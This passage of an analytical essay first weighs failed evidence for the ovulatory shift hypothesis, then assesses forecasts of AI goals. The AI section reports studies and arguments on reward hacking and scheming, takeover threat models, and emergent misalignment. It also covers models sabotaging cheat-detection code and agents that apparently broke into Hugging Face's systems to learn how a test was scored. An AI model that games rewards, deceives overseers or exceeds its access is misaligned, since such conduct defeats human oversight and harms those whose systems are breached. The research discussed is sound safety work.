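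Julia Jünger and her colleagues ran the studies of 157 women's judgements of bodies and of voices. In the preregistered study of bodies, women in the fertile phase of their cycle gave men's bodies higher ratings for attractiveness than at other times, both for sex and for a long-term relationship. Only women with partners showed this increase. It was no greater for masculine bodies than for others, so the women's preferences among men stayed the same.

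In a later preregistered study, 157 women watched videos of 70 men talking to a woman. Their preferences for competitive or flirtatious behaviour did not change across two cycles, which contradicts the earlier finding from the lunch-date videos.

In *A longitudinal evaluation of ovulatory cycle shifts in women's mate attraction*, Stern, Kordsmeyer and Penke tested 257 women four times each. The women rated 40 male bodies, 40 female bodies and 40 objects. The objects were a useful control because a woman in a good mood might rate everything higher. The researchers preregistered the study and used hormone tests to estimate fertility, but found only weak evidence of any shift.

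Studies have not supported related predictions either. The pill prevents ovulation, so it should weaken a preference that increases around ovulation. *Birth control pills do not alter women's preferences for masculine faces* (Dolan, 2025) compared women on the pill with women on a placebo and found no meaningful difference in their preferences for masculine or symmetrical faces. Another prediction was that women would avoid male relatives when fertile, to reduce the risk of incest. *No increased inbreeding avoidance during the ovulatory phase of the menstrual cycle* (2022) tested women's reactions to faces that resembled their own, and had other women keep diaries of whom they spent time with, but neither study supported the prediction.

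Gildersleeve had also found evidence that women become more attractive to men when fertile, partly through their scent. Zetzsche, Weiß and colleagues (2024) tested the scent effect using both people's ratings and chemical analysis, and did not confirm it (*Combined perceptual and chemical analyses show no compelling evidence for ovulatory cycle shifts in women's body odour*).

The review *Menstrual cycle variation in women's mating psychology* (2023) calls the findings on the ovulatory shift hypothesis conflicting, whereas Costello and colleagues counted the hypothesis among the field's refuted ones in 2026. The second description seems more accurate for shifts as large as the early studies reported. A very small shift remains possible, as does one in some preference that nobody has tested properly.

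### Replies from defenders

Some researchers argue that asking women to imagine a short-term or long-term relationship is too artificial to reveal real preferences. Jones and colleagues reply that women in the new studies did judge men differently for the two kinds of relationship, so they took the instruction seriously, but the difference did not change with fertility. Jones and colleagues also point out that the early studies used the same method, and that it is unreasonable to accept it only when the result is positive.

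The larger studies did not find that women's preference for masculine faces changed with their hormones. Other defenders can cite the 36 women whose preference did change, but they were a small part of one study.

The shift might also be left over from an earlier species. Haselton told UCLA (2014) that she and Gildersleeve found this idea plausible too. Females of a species that did not form lasting pairs might have benefited from choosing different males at different times, and women might have inherited the tendency without benefiting from it. There is some evidence for such a shift in other primates. In one study, female chimpanzees mated repeatedly with high-ranking males more often on their most fertile days, but did not do so with low-ranking males. This version of the hypothesis avoids the doubtful claim that ancestral women gained from affairs, but it is still wrong if women do not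 have the shift.

### A general rise in desire

Jones and colleagues favour a simpler account, in which women's sexual desire increases around ovulation but their taste in men stays the same. The increase would make sex more likely when it can lead to conception. Oestradiol, a hormone that is high around ovulation, increases sexual behaviour when given to female macaques, so women may share this effect with other primates.

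The best evidence comes from a study of 1,043 women who completed over 26,000 diary entries. Around ovulation they reported more desire for other men, as the theory about affairs predicts, but also more desire for their own partners. Other researchers have found that desire for solitary sexual activity also changes with hormones, which a theory about choosing better genes does not predict.

Defenders of the original theory had evidence that the increase depended on a woman's partner. In *Ovulatory Shifts in Women's Attractions to Primary Partners and Other Men*, Larson, Pillsworth and Haselton (2012) studied 41 couples and confirmed ovulation with hormone tests. They reported that the change in a woman's attraction to her partner and to other men depended on how sexually attractive her partner was. According to Jones and colleagues, the diary study did not reliably reproduce earlier findings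 that desire for other men increased more in women with less attractive partners.

This new account reverses Gildersleeve's 2014 claim that women's preferences changed systematically across the cycle while their general sexual desire showed no clear pattern.

Wood and colleagues propose another alternative, in which women adapt their preferences to the roles their society gives men and women. This could explain why preferences differ between societies, and it gives no reason to expect them to change over the menstrual cycle. It does not explain why desire rises around ovulation, which Jones's account explains better.

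### Which premise failed?

The fifth premise was the first to fail. Researchers did not find the predicted shift when they tested for it properly, although most published studies had seemed to support the premise for more than a decade.

The fourth premise held up well. Few other theories predict that women will prefer masculine men only on certain days and mainly for affairs, so confirming this prediction would have been strong evidence for the hypothesis. For the same reason, its failure is considerable evidence against the reasoning behind it but little evidence about rival theories. At least one of the first three premises was probably wrong, although the new studies cannot show which.

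The first premise requires that ancestral women faced a choice between good genes and good care, and that masculinity or symmetry helped them tell which men offered each. *No evidence that sociosexual orientation moderates effects of conception probability* (2023) says there is only weak evidence that men with masculine faces have stronger immune systems and healthier children. If masculine faces were not a sign of good genes, women had nothing to gain from preferring them on fertile days.

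The second premise is doubtful because the benefit may have been rare, since it depended on affairs that led to conception and that the partner did not discover. Ancestral women also had fewer cycles in which to use such a preference than most women do today, because they spent more of their lives pregnant or breastfeeding. Gildersleeve replies that some birds seem to have evolved similar behaviour although affairs account for as little as 1% to 5% of matings. That shows selection can respond to rare events, but not that it did so in humans.

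The third premise may be the weakest. The argument shows that a shift could have been useful, but not that every good solution needs one. A woman could prefer men with signs of good genes throughout her cycle and weigh those signs against other qualities. Wood and colleagues' figures fit this possibility. Women preferred masculine men to less masculine ones by 0.46 standard deviations on both fertile and other days. For dominant men, the figures were 0.64 on fertile days and 0.66 on other days. A general rise in desire would also make conception more likely without any change in taste.

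### Progress or rescue?

The move from good genes to general desire dropped the old account's central prediction, that women's taste in men changes over the cycle. Critics have long complained that evolutionary psychologists replace each failed story with another, and this move could look like an example, but it did not protect the old account. Some supporters of the new account had defended the dropped prediction themselves. In 2013 Jones and DeBruine joined Gildersleeve in criticising work by Christine Harris, who had failed to find the shift. Five years later Jones and DeBruine published a review that largely agreed with Harris about the evidence, which shows that they could give up a hypothesis they had defended.

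The idea that the shift is left over from an earlier species is closer to an ad hoc defense of the hypothesis. It lets researchers keep the hypothesis even if the shift doesn't benefit women, and it has not led to a confirmed new prediction about women.

The account based on general desire is less clearly progressive by Lakatos's criterion. Jones and colleagues adopted it partly because it fitted results they already had, so it accommodates those results rather than predicting them. It is also a more modest claim, and a psychologist who thought that hormones affect desire only as a side effect would expect much the same pattern. Jones and colleagues suggest that the rise in desire may reflect a change in women's priorities when they are fertile. If so, other motives, such as interest in food, should weaken around ovulation, and the same hormones should predict both changes. A side effect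 confined to sexual desire would not produce this pattern, though a broader effect of hormones on appetite might.

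## How AI goals are forecast from training, and how the forecasts have fared

Researchers could test the ovulatory shift hypothesis on living women, although doing it well took many years. Forecasts about the goals of AI systems are often harder to test, because many concern systems more capable than any that exist. Forecasters predict a model's goals from how developers train it, but they disagree about which features of training matter most. Some of their reasoning also applies to existing models, so researchers can test it on those.

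### Playing the training game

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagined a company that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Human raters and automatic checks score its work on a wide range of difficult tasks. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To do research well, Alex has to understand the world, including the fact that it is a model in training and the way its raters think.
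2. The raters make systematic mistakes, so an answer that misleads them sometimes scores higher than an honest one.
3. Training pushes Alex towards whatever scores highest. Alex therefore learns to look as helpful and safe as possible, and to disregard what its developers want whenever that scores better. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".
4. Once many copies of Alex are doing research in the real world, people understand less and less of their work. Eventually Alex could get more reward by seizing control of the reward process than by pleasing its raters.

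As an example of the second step, Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. Alex would have scored higher by hiding any evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun.

Cotra thinks Alex might want reward, or might instead develop a mixture of proxies, which are other goals that happened to go along with high scores in training. Freedom from human control would help with most of those goals too, so she expects an attempted takeover in either case. She considers a takeover more likely than not, assuming that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce such models, and that companies take only basic precautions.

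The third step depends on how often misleading the raters increases reward. If it never did, an honest model would score as well as one that played the training game, and reward alone would not favour either. Cotra accepts this, but thinks developers would find it very hard to remove every such case. The fourth step is less secure, because it concerns a situation Alex never met in training. Training cannot have rewarded or punished its behaviour there, so the forecast depends on how Alex generalises from what it learned.

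Cotra's forecast is also hard to test. If developers correct a model's bad behaviour and the behaviour stops, the model may have become safer, or it may have learned what its developers check for. She expects optimists and pessimists to cite the same evidence for years.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, denies that a model trained by reward must come to want reward. In a 2022 essay on his website, TurnTrout, he argued that reward merely strengthens whatever processes in the model led to it. If developers reward a robot for picking up litter, they strengthen its routines for recognising litter, moving towards it and putting it away, none of which requires a concept of reward. Turner concluded that agents trained this way would not primarily value the reward signal for its own sake.

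According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern Branwen replied that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. This seems right for a program that predicts the reward of each possible action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. Turner's claim concerns methods that adjust a model after scoring its actions, which do not require the model to predict its reward.

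In a later post on TurnTrout, Turner drops one of his arguments against reward-seeking, which was that a system would have to start seeking reward early in training, before it could have a concept of reward. Language models are pretrained on text about reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still expects ordinary training not to produce it spontaneously.

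### Counting the goals that score well

If many different goals would lead a model to score well, a forecaster has to decide how likely each one is. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) estimates how likely training is to produce what he calls schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer has to understand that it is in training, care about something beyond the "episode" (the period over which training pushes it to earn reward), and conclude that scoring well now will help it gain power.

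Carlsmith sets out what he calls the counting argument:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score highly, such as doing what its developers intend or getting reward.
2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because power helps with most of them and scoring highly is a step towards power.
3. More of the goals that lead to high scores therefore belong to schemers.
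4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Training may find some goals more easily than others. Suppose that 90 out of 100 high-scoring goals belong to schemers. If training were equally likely to produce each goal, the chance of a schemer would be 90%. If each of the other ten goals were 20 times as likely as each schemer goal, the chance would be 90/(90 + 200), or about 31%. The grain problem also affects the count, since "make paperclips" could be one goal or a thousand, depending on whether each size and colour of paperclip is counted separately.

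Carlsmith himself relies on a weaker, "hazy" version of the argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless there is a good reason to rule it out. He admits that this is "not especially principled". If developers use standard methods to train a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and knows it is in training, he puts the chance of scheming at about 25%.

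Carlsmith gives several reasons for not making his estimate higher. Planning to gain power takes extra reasoning, which may lower a schemer's score. Before a model understands that it is in training, training will penalise long-term goals whenever they reduce its reward. Scoring well may also fail to protect a model's goals from change. Carlsmith imagines stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him stack them better. By the end he might care mainly about bricks, or at least prefer different charities.

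### Asking which motives get themselves selected

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which covers schemers and several other possibilities in one framework. They start from "cognitive patterns", the parts of a model's processing that drive its actions. Some patterns lead to actions that training rewards, so training preserves and strengthens them, and they go on to influence what the model does after its release. A forecaster therefore asks which patterns would do most to get themselves selected. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives three main answers:

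| Pattern | What it aims at | What to expect after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or being selected, for its own sake | New and creative ways of getting high scores |
| Schemer | Power, for the sake of some long-term goal | Attempts to weaken human oversight or shape later models |
| Kludge | A collection of proxies that worked in training | Familiar shortcuts, but probably no ambitious new strategies |

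All three would behave much the same during training. Suppose a model has to write a program, and an automatic check runs the program on five examples. Any of the three might simply write the five expected answers into the program. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Someone who saw only the cheating could not tell which kind of model had done it.

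The framework is useful because it makes the rival explanations explicit, but it doesn't determine which is correct. To choose among them, a forecaster needs some idea of which patterns training finds most easily, as Carlsmith does. The follow-up post says the framework omits a model's own reflection on its goals, which "might be the dominant cause" of its motives. It also predicts that models will influence one another's motives once they can remember more and work together for longer, much as culture influences people's.

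### The goals forecast for AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which a fictional company builds increasingly capable models. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers what one of them, Agent-3, would aim at. Three of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, estimated the chance that each kind of goal would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour:

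| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in the company's written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or things useful for most goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Each author's percentages add up to 250% or more because a model can have several goals at once, so each expects at least two and a half of these kinds of goal to matter, on average. All three also think different goals will probably control the model's behavior in different situations. For example, Agent-3 might obey its specification where the wording is explicit, and otherwise do whatever would have earned reward.

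Kokotajlo gives reasons for and against each possibility. The main argument for reward as the goal is that a model which sometimes put another goal first would score lower on those occasions, and training would correct it. But such occasions may be too rare to matter. People also learn from something like reward in the brain, yet few care about it above everything else. A proxy might be as simple as a number on a screen. If Agent-3 had trained on thousands of video games, a score counter in its office software might distract it from its work.

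The authors disagree most about reward, where Kokotajlo's estimate is ten times Larsen's, although both were considering the same imaginary training process. The story needed a specific outcome, so its later models come to value things such as knowledge and resources for their own sake. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving this outcome a chance of "maybe 10% or 20%". The broad categories are more likely to be right but much harder to refute, because a model that valued almost anything would fit "something else".

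### Characters learned from text

Another kind of forecast starts with what a language model learns before it receives any reward. To predict text by many different people, a model must learn how a doctor, a teenager or a villain would continue a sentence. Later training may settle the model into one of these characters. Kokotajlo includes this idea under "something else", and points out that a model might take its goals from science fiction about AI. Turner has a similar worry on TurnTrout: models have been trained on text saying that clever AI systems always seek reward, and may seek it themselves once they regard themselves as clever AI systems.

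A forecaster who takes this view needs to know not only how well a behaviour scores but also what the training text associates with it. In an early Anthropic experiment that supports this view, models trained on documents claiming that AI systems tend to cheat for reward became more likely to cheat. Kokotajlo notes that it is an open question whether such an effect survives a lot of later reinforcement learning.

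### Errors predicted from next-word training

The clearest predictions with published results concern errors rather than goals. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what mistakes to expect from a system trained to predict the next word of internet text. They modelled their approach on Marr's computational level, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents their work as an example of it. McCoy and colleagues compare their approach with explaining why Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year, has a better spatial memory than a related jay that relies much less on buried seeds.

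They predicted that models would do better at:

- common tasks than equally complex rare ones
- tasks where the correct answer is a probable piece of text
- tasks where the input is probable, though this should matter less.

The second prediction is the most interesting, because it should hold even for tasks with a single correct answer that anyone could reach by following a rule. One such task is decoding a message in which every letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues derive the prediction from Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

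P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the coded message fits a proposed answer, and the second measures how common that answer is in ordinary text. If a model represented the code perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, but a real model is less certain. Suppose the first factor is ten times as high for the correct answer as for a wrong one. The wrong answer then wins by 5 to 1 if it is 50 times as common as the correct one, but loses by 5 to 1 if it is only twice as common. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

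They tested the predictions on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy when more probable | Accuracy when less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

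A person who had learned the rule for decoding a shift cipher would probably do about equally well with a shift of 12 or 13. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not "exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, which is much more common online. With a shift of 12, it wrongly produced a sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

These results support the reasoning well, though researchers already knew that neural networks do better on tasks they have practised more. The effect of the answer's probability is better evidence, because someone who thought GPT-4 had simply learned the decoding rule would not expect it. McCoy and colleagues also matched the high- and medium-probability sentences for word length, so word length cannot explain the difference between those two groups. But they chose tasks on which they expected models to struggle, so the figures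 do not measure how often GPT-4 made such errors in ordinary use.

### Later models and the same errors

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in 2024, provided a further test because OpenAI had also trained it by reinforcement learning to reason through problems. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1's accuracy at decoding ciphers still rose with the probability of the answer, from 47% to 92%. The gap between common and rare tasks had largely disappeared, and o1 made acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words. But it still did worse on rare versions of harder problems, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. On some rare tasks, o1 also wrote much longer reasoning to reach the same accuracy as on the common ones.

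McCoy and colleagues regard both the improvement and the remaining errors as consistent with their approach, since o1's training probably combined next-word prediction with practice at reasoning. That is reasonable, but o1 was a weaker test of their approach than GPT-4. They had said that the new training might make o1 less prone to these errors and that next-word training might preserve them, but not how large either effect would be, so almost any result between GPT-4's performance and perfection would have fitted.

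*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The model handled ciphers with a shift of three, the version Julius Caesar made famous, better than those with other shifts, and did worse when the hidden message was made of nonsense words. The paper attributes this pattern to contamination, meaning that much of the test material had already appeared in the training data. This is close to what McCoy and colleagues had predicted, since a task is common when training text contains many examples of it.

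Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date. The method remains useful, and researchers have refined it. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) gives small models from Google and Meta random strings to decode. No shift fits a random string better than any other, so a consistent bias toward one shift must come from the model rather than the message.

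A tendency to produce probable text is not a goal in either sense that AI researchers use. Before testing a model, McCoy and colleagues could also calculate or estimate how common a task or sentence was, but nobody has a comparable measure of how easily training produces honesty, reward-seeking or a desire for power.

### A result that few researchers expected

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without a warning. The trained model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were clearly objectionable, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

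Before publishing, the research team showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Those surveyed found the real results highly surprising. Their answers are unusually good evidence of what the field expected, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it.

One would not expect this result from an argument about reward, because answers about enslaving humans did not help the model reproduce the examples of unsafe code. The idea that models learn characters from text explains it better. People who secretly give others dangerous code are usually careless or malicious, so training on such examples may have made the model act like a malicious character in general. In a comparison from the same study, the user in the training examples asked for unsafe code for a computer security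 class. The assistant gave the same code, but the trained model did not become broadly malicious, which fits this explanation.

The idea of learned characters was older than the experiment but, judging by the survey, few people had used it to predict anything like the main result. Its explanation of that result is therefore mostly after the fact. The idea became more valuable when researchers could use it to predict the effect of changing the instructions in training.

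### The same cheating with different instructions

Anthropic published such a test in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. One trick made a program stop early in a way the automatic check counted as success. The model learned to cheat, as one would expect from the reward. It also became more willing to deceive people about its goals and to cooperate with malicious users, although the training had not rewarded either. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

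They then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated at almost every opportunity, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think the model had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad intentions, and that permission to cheat broke the association.

The result is a serious problem for inferring a model's goals from its reward alone. The tasks, the rewards and most of the rewarded behaviour were the same, yet the models generalised very differently. The result is also better evidence for the idea of learned characters than the original discovery, because the comparison with the security class had already given researchers reason to expect permission to matter, and the experiment could have shown that it didn't.

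Another possible explanation does not require a character that the model had met in text. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, while one that cheats without permission is ignoring what its users want, so training may have strengthened obedience in the first case and disobedience in the second. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that most research on characters, or "personas", does not look for evidence that would distinguish one possible motive from another. To distinguish the two explanations here, researchers could train models on text in which cheats are usually kind and trustworthy. Cheating without permission should then do much less harm to the model's other behaviour if learned associations explain the result, but the change of text should matter little if disobedience explains it.

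### Cheating for a score

Reward hacking is now common in advanced models, but this gives Cotra's forecast only limited support because, as she noted in 2022, researchers already had plenty of examples of systems that earned reward in unintended ways. Her less obvious prediction was that models would come to do this knowingly, using their understanding of how people judge them.

An incident in July 2026 is closer to that prediction. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the research group Redwood Research. Cotra, who worked on the investigation, said the agents had developed a "universal cheat". METR concluded in its August report that they seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

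The agents went to great lengths to influence a score. Cotra's argument had given reason to expect this four years earlier. But this was a test, and a high score would not necessarily bring any reward. Kokotajlo had distinguished between a model whose goal is reward itself and one that does whatever would have earned reward in training. The incident seems to fit the second description at least as well as the first. It would also fit a kludge that had learned to study how any task it met was scored.

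A model's written reasoning may not show whether it wants reward for its own sake. On TurnTrout, Turner considers a model that writes that it should do something to get a higher reward. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, copying how it has read that AI systems think, or seeking reward as a means to something else. It may also want reward for its own sake, which is the only one of these possibilities that would contradict his 2022 essay.

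Turner cites a study in which Anthropic researchers gradually encouraged Claude to cheat and then gave it the chance to alter its own reward function. By his count, it altered the function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The study came after his essay, so the result counts as a successful advance prediction. However, the result is weak evidence against Cotra, because a model playing the training game would also avoid tampering if it thought its developers would notice.

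He has since stated what would prove him wrong. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model would have to choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. It would have to do so more than 70% of the time, across a wide range of tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by altering stored scores or deceiving whoever assigns them. Such a result would be strong evidence that reward can become a model's goal. The lack of one would be weaker evidence that it can't, because a model might have reward as its goal and never find a safe opportunity to tamper with it.

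## Whether forecasting AI goals is the same inference

Forecasters often support predictions about AI goals by comparing training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people want food, love and status, and many use contraception. Training may likewise select models for one thing and produce models with a different goal. The comparison now appears in teaching texts such as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

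### The evolution analogy

The best-known version of the analogy comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser that searches through possible settings of a model's parameters, and it may find a model that is also an optimiser, with an objective of its own. In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to training and the human brain to the model.

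A model's objective can differ from the training objective because training scores only the model's behavior, and different objectives can produce the same behavior. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that a model is rewarded whenever the lamp comes on. A model whose goal is to press the button and a model whose goal is light will behave identically and receive the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favor either model, even though the delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button.

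Hubinger and colleagues also explain why selection might favour goals other than fitness. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Food, company and freedom from pain were therefore more practical goals than fitness.

People do not want fitness above all else. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks whether readers would agree to be killed now if their atoms were then made into something that would do everything possible to spread their genes. Few people would want this.

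Human evolution shows that selection can produce minds whose goals differ from what it selected for, but a single case is little evidence of how often this happens. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the analogy more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that it would have been hard to predict that humans would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would have large, colourful tails, and that it will be just as hard to predict what AI systems will do once they have more power. The essay criticises their arguments for not being rooted in evidence.

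The ice cream example supports a more moderate conclusion, that forward inference would have predicted the general preference but missed the details. Someone who knew that sugar and fat were nourishing and scarce could have predicted that people would like both, but not that they would like them frozen. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the details matter a great deal in a very capable system, which might satisfy a familiar preference in a way nobody foresaw.

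### Human learning as a better comparison

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that the analogy compares the wrong things. Selection acted on genomes, and a genome only specifies how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person then acquires values by learning. Training adjusts the model itself, so Pope thinks it resembles one person's learning much more than the evolution of a species. We also have more evidence about learning, because billions of people have grown up in different conditions, while humans evolved only once. He roughly estimated that 60% of the evidence about how goals develop should come from human learning and 4% from human evolution. He later gave more weight to results from machine learning.

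The comparison with learning is more encouraging. Someone who grew up loving dogs will probably not want a world without dogs, however much power they gain. People's goals still differ from the reward signals in their brains, since most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a family member. Pope accepts this and claims only that the values people develop are fairly predictable from what they have found rewarding.

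His best argument is that selection could not make our distant ancestors value inclusive fitness, because none of them had the concept. They could not differ in how much they valued it, and selection cannot favour a trait that does not vary. The fact that humans do not value fitness is therefore weak evidence about what a model will value if it already understands its training objective. A language model has learned from text about both reward and what AI developers intend, so training could strengthen a desire for either.

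Critics of Pope reply that human learning works well only because evolution had already built suitable rewards into the brain. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who writes about AI alignment, illustrates this with a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators. Each creature had an action network, which selected its behaviour, and an evaluation network, which rated its situation. The creature learned to do whatever led to higher ratings. Genes fixed how the evaluation network rated each situation, and in the early generations the ratings were mostly wrong, so learning could make a creature more likely to run towards predators. Learning became useful only after many generations of selection had improved the ratings.

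AI developers choose what to reward, as selection did in the simulation. Miller points out that enormous numbers of animals died because their brains rewarded the wrong things, and he infers that developers should be very cautious about getting it right in their first few attempts. But natural selection solves every problem by trial and error, including problems that an engineer would find easy, so the number of deaths does not show that choosing what to reward is hard.

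Miller also observes that animals have separate motives for finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators, rather than a single desire to maximise fitness. He therefore doubts that one master objective could make an AI system safe. He would rather divide the task, and suggests that preventing cyber-attacks and looking after children, for example, might need different solutions. This is the evolutionary psychologists' argument for specialised mechanisms applied to AI, and it has the same weakness, because a single mechanism could meet several standards of success.

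Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Pope that training differs greatly from natural selection, but they draw a more pessimistic conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on their book's website, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. The genome was too small to specify every situation in which lying helps, so genes that made people care about honesty and friendship were a simple way to make them look trustworthy. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that empathy was a similar shortcut, because a brain could use itself to model similar brains. An AI model can learn how drunk people talk without getting drunk, and it likewise has room to learn how friendly people talk without becoming friendly.

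The differences between training and natural selection are a good reason not to expect training to produce human kindness automatically. But the more the two processes differ, the less we can infer about AI from human evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that even a second run of evolution, starting from roughly the level of jellyfish, would almost certainly give different results. If so, the one run we know about is poor evidence of what a different process will produce.

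In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope makes a related point about abilities. Some forecasters expect AI systems to suddenly become much more capable, as humans did on an evolutionary timescale. For most of evolution, nearly everything an animal learned disappeared when it died, and human abilities grew quickly once people could pass on their knowledge. Training already preserves what a model learns from one step to the next, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump.

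### Whether fitness is a fixed target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI safety, argues that AI systems should be much more likely than humans to do what their training selected for, because natural selection did not aim at fitness the way developers aim at a training objective. In his view, fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the favoured traits keep changing. For example, pale moths were well camouflaged in England until factory soot darkened their surroundings. Dark moths then became common, and pale ones returned when the pollution fell. By contrast, developers who train a model to classify pictures score it on the same thing throughout.

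Defenders of the analogy reply that the behavior training rewards can change too. When programs learn the board game Go by playing against each other, a tactic that beats weak opponents stops earning reward once every opponent can counter it. Sotala answers that the program still has to win, whereas selection can reverse completely. For example, making a toxin benefits some bacteria while their rivals are vulnerable, but wastes energy once all the survivors are immune.

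Sotala's answer seems to compare a goal with a tactic. Making the toxin is like a tactic in Go, and leaving descendants, which the bacteria had to do throughout, is like winning. But he is right that a program trained on Go is scored on winning itself, while selection gave people many separate motives that only tended to help them leave descendants.

He also questions the usual example of contraception. Parents limited family size by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception, and foragers tended to have fewer children than farmers. Selection may therefore have produced a preference for having more or fewer children depending on circumstances, and people with small families may still be acting on it. A critic objected that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses much energy.

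Both sides can accept that people want much the same things as their ancestors did. They disagree about how reassuring this is, because an old desire can have new effects. People have always feared disease, but only recently could that fear lead them to eradicate smallpox. Sotala thinks our ancestors would have understood and admired that achievement, so he sees human values as fairly stable. His critics reply that an AI system with stable goals could also do things its developers had never seen, and that these might be much less welcome.

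### Selection among AI systems

Natural selection might also apply literally to AI. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems already meet Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they vary, their copies or successors inherit their features, and some leave more copies or successors than others. Natural selection usually produces selfish animals, so Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to produce selfish, power-seeking AI.

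The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. The traits that selection favours therefore depend on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider present AI systems domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. They agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour selfishness if AI systems "went feral" and copied themselves without human control. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* similarly compares breeding to the training of a single model.

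Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people also breed dogs to fight. In response to worries about competition, they point out that flying and nuclear power became safer despite it, partly because of regulation. They also argue that developers may be able to select useful AI systems without understanding how they work, just as breeders shaped animals and crops without knowing about DNA. But breeding sometimes had harmful accidental results, such as poisonous potatoes.

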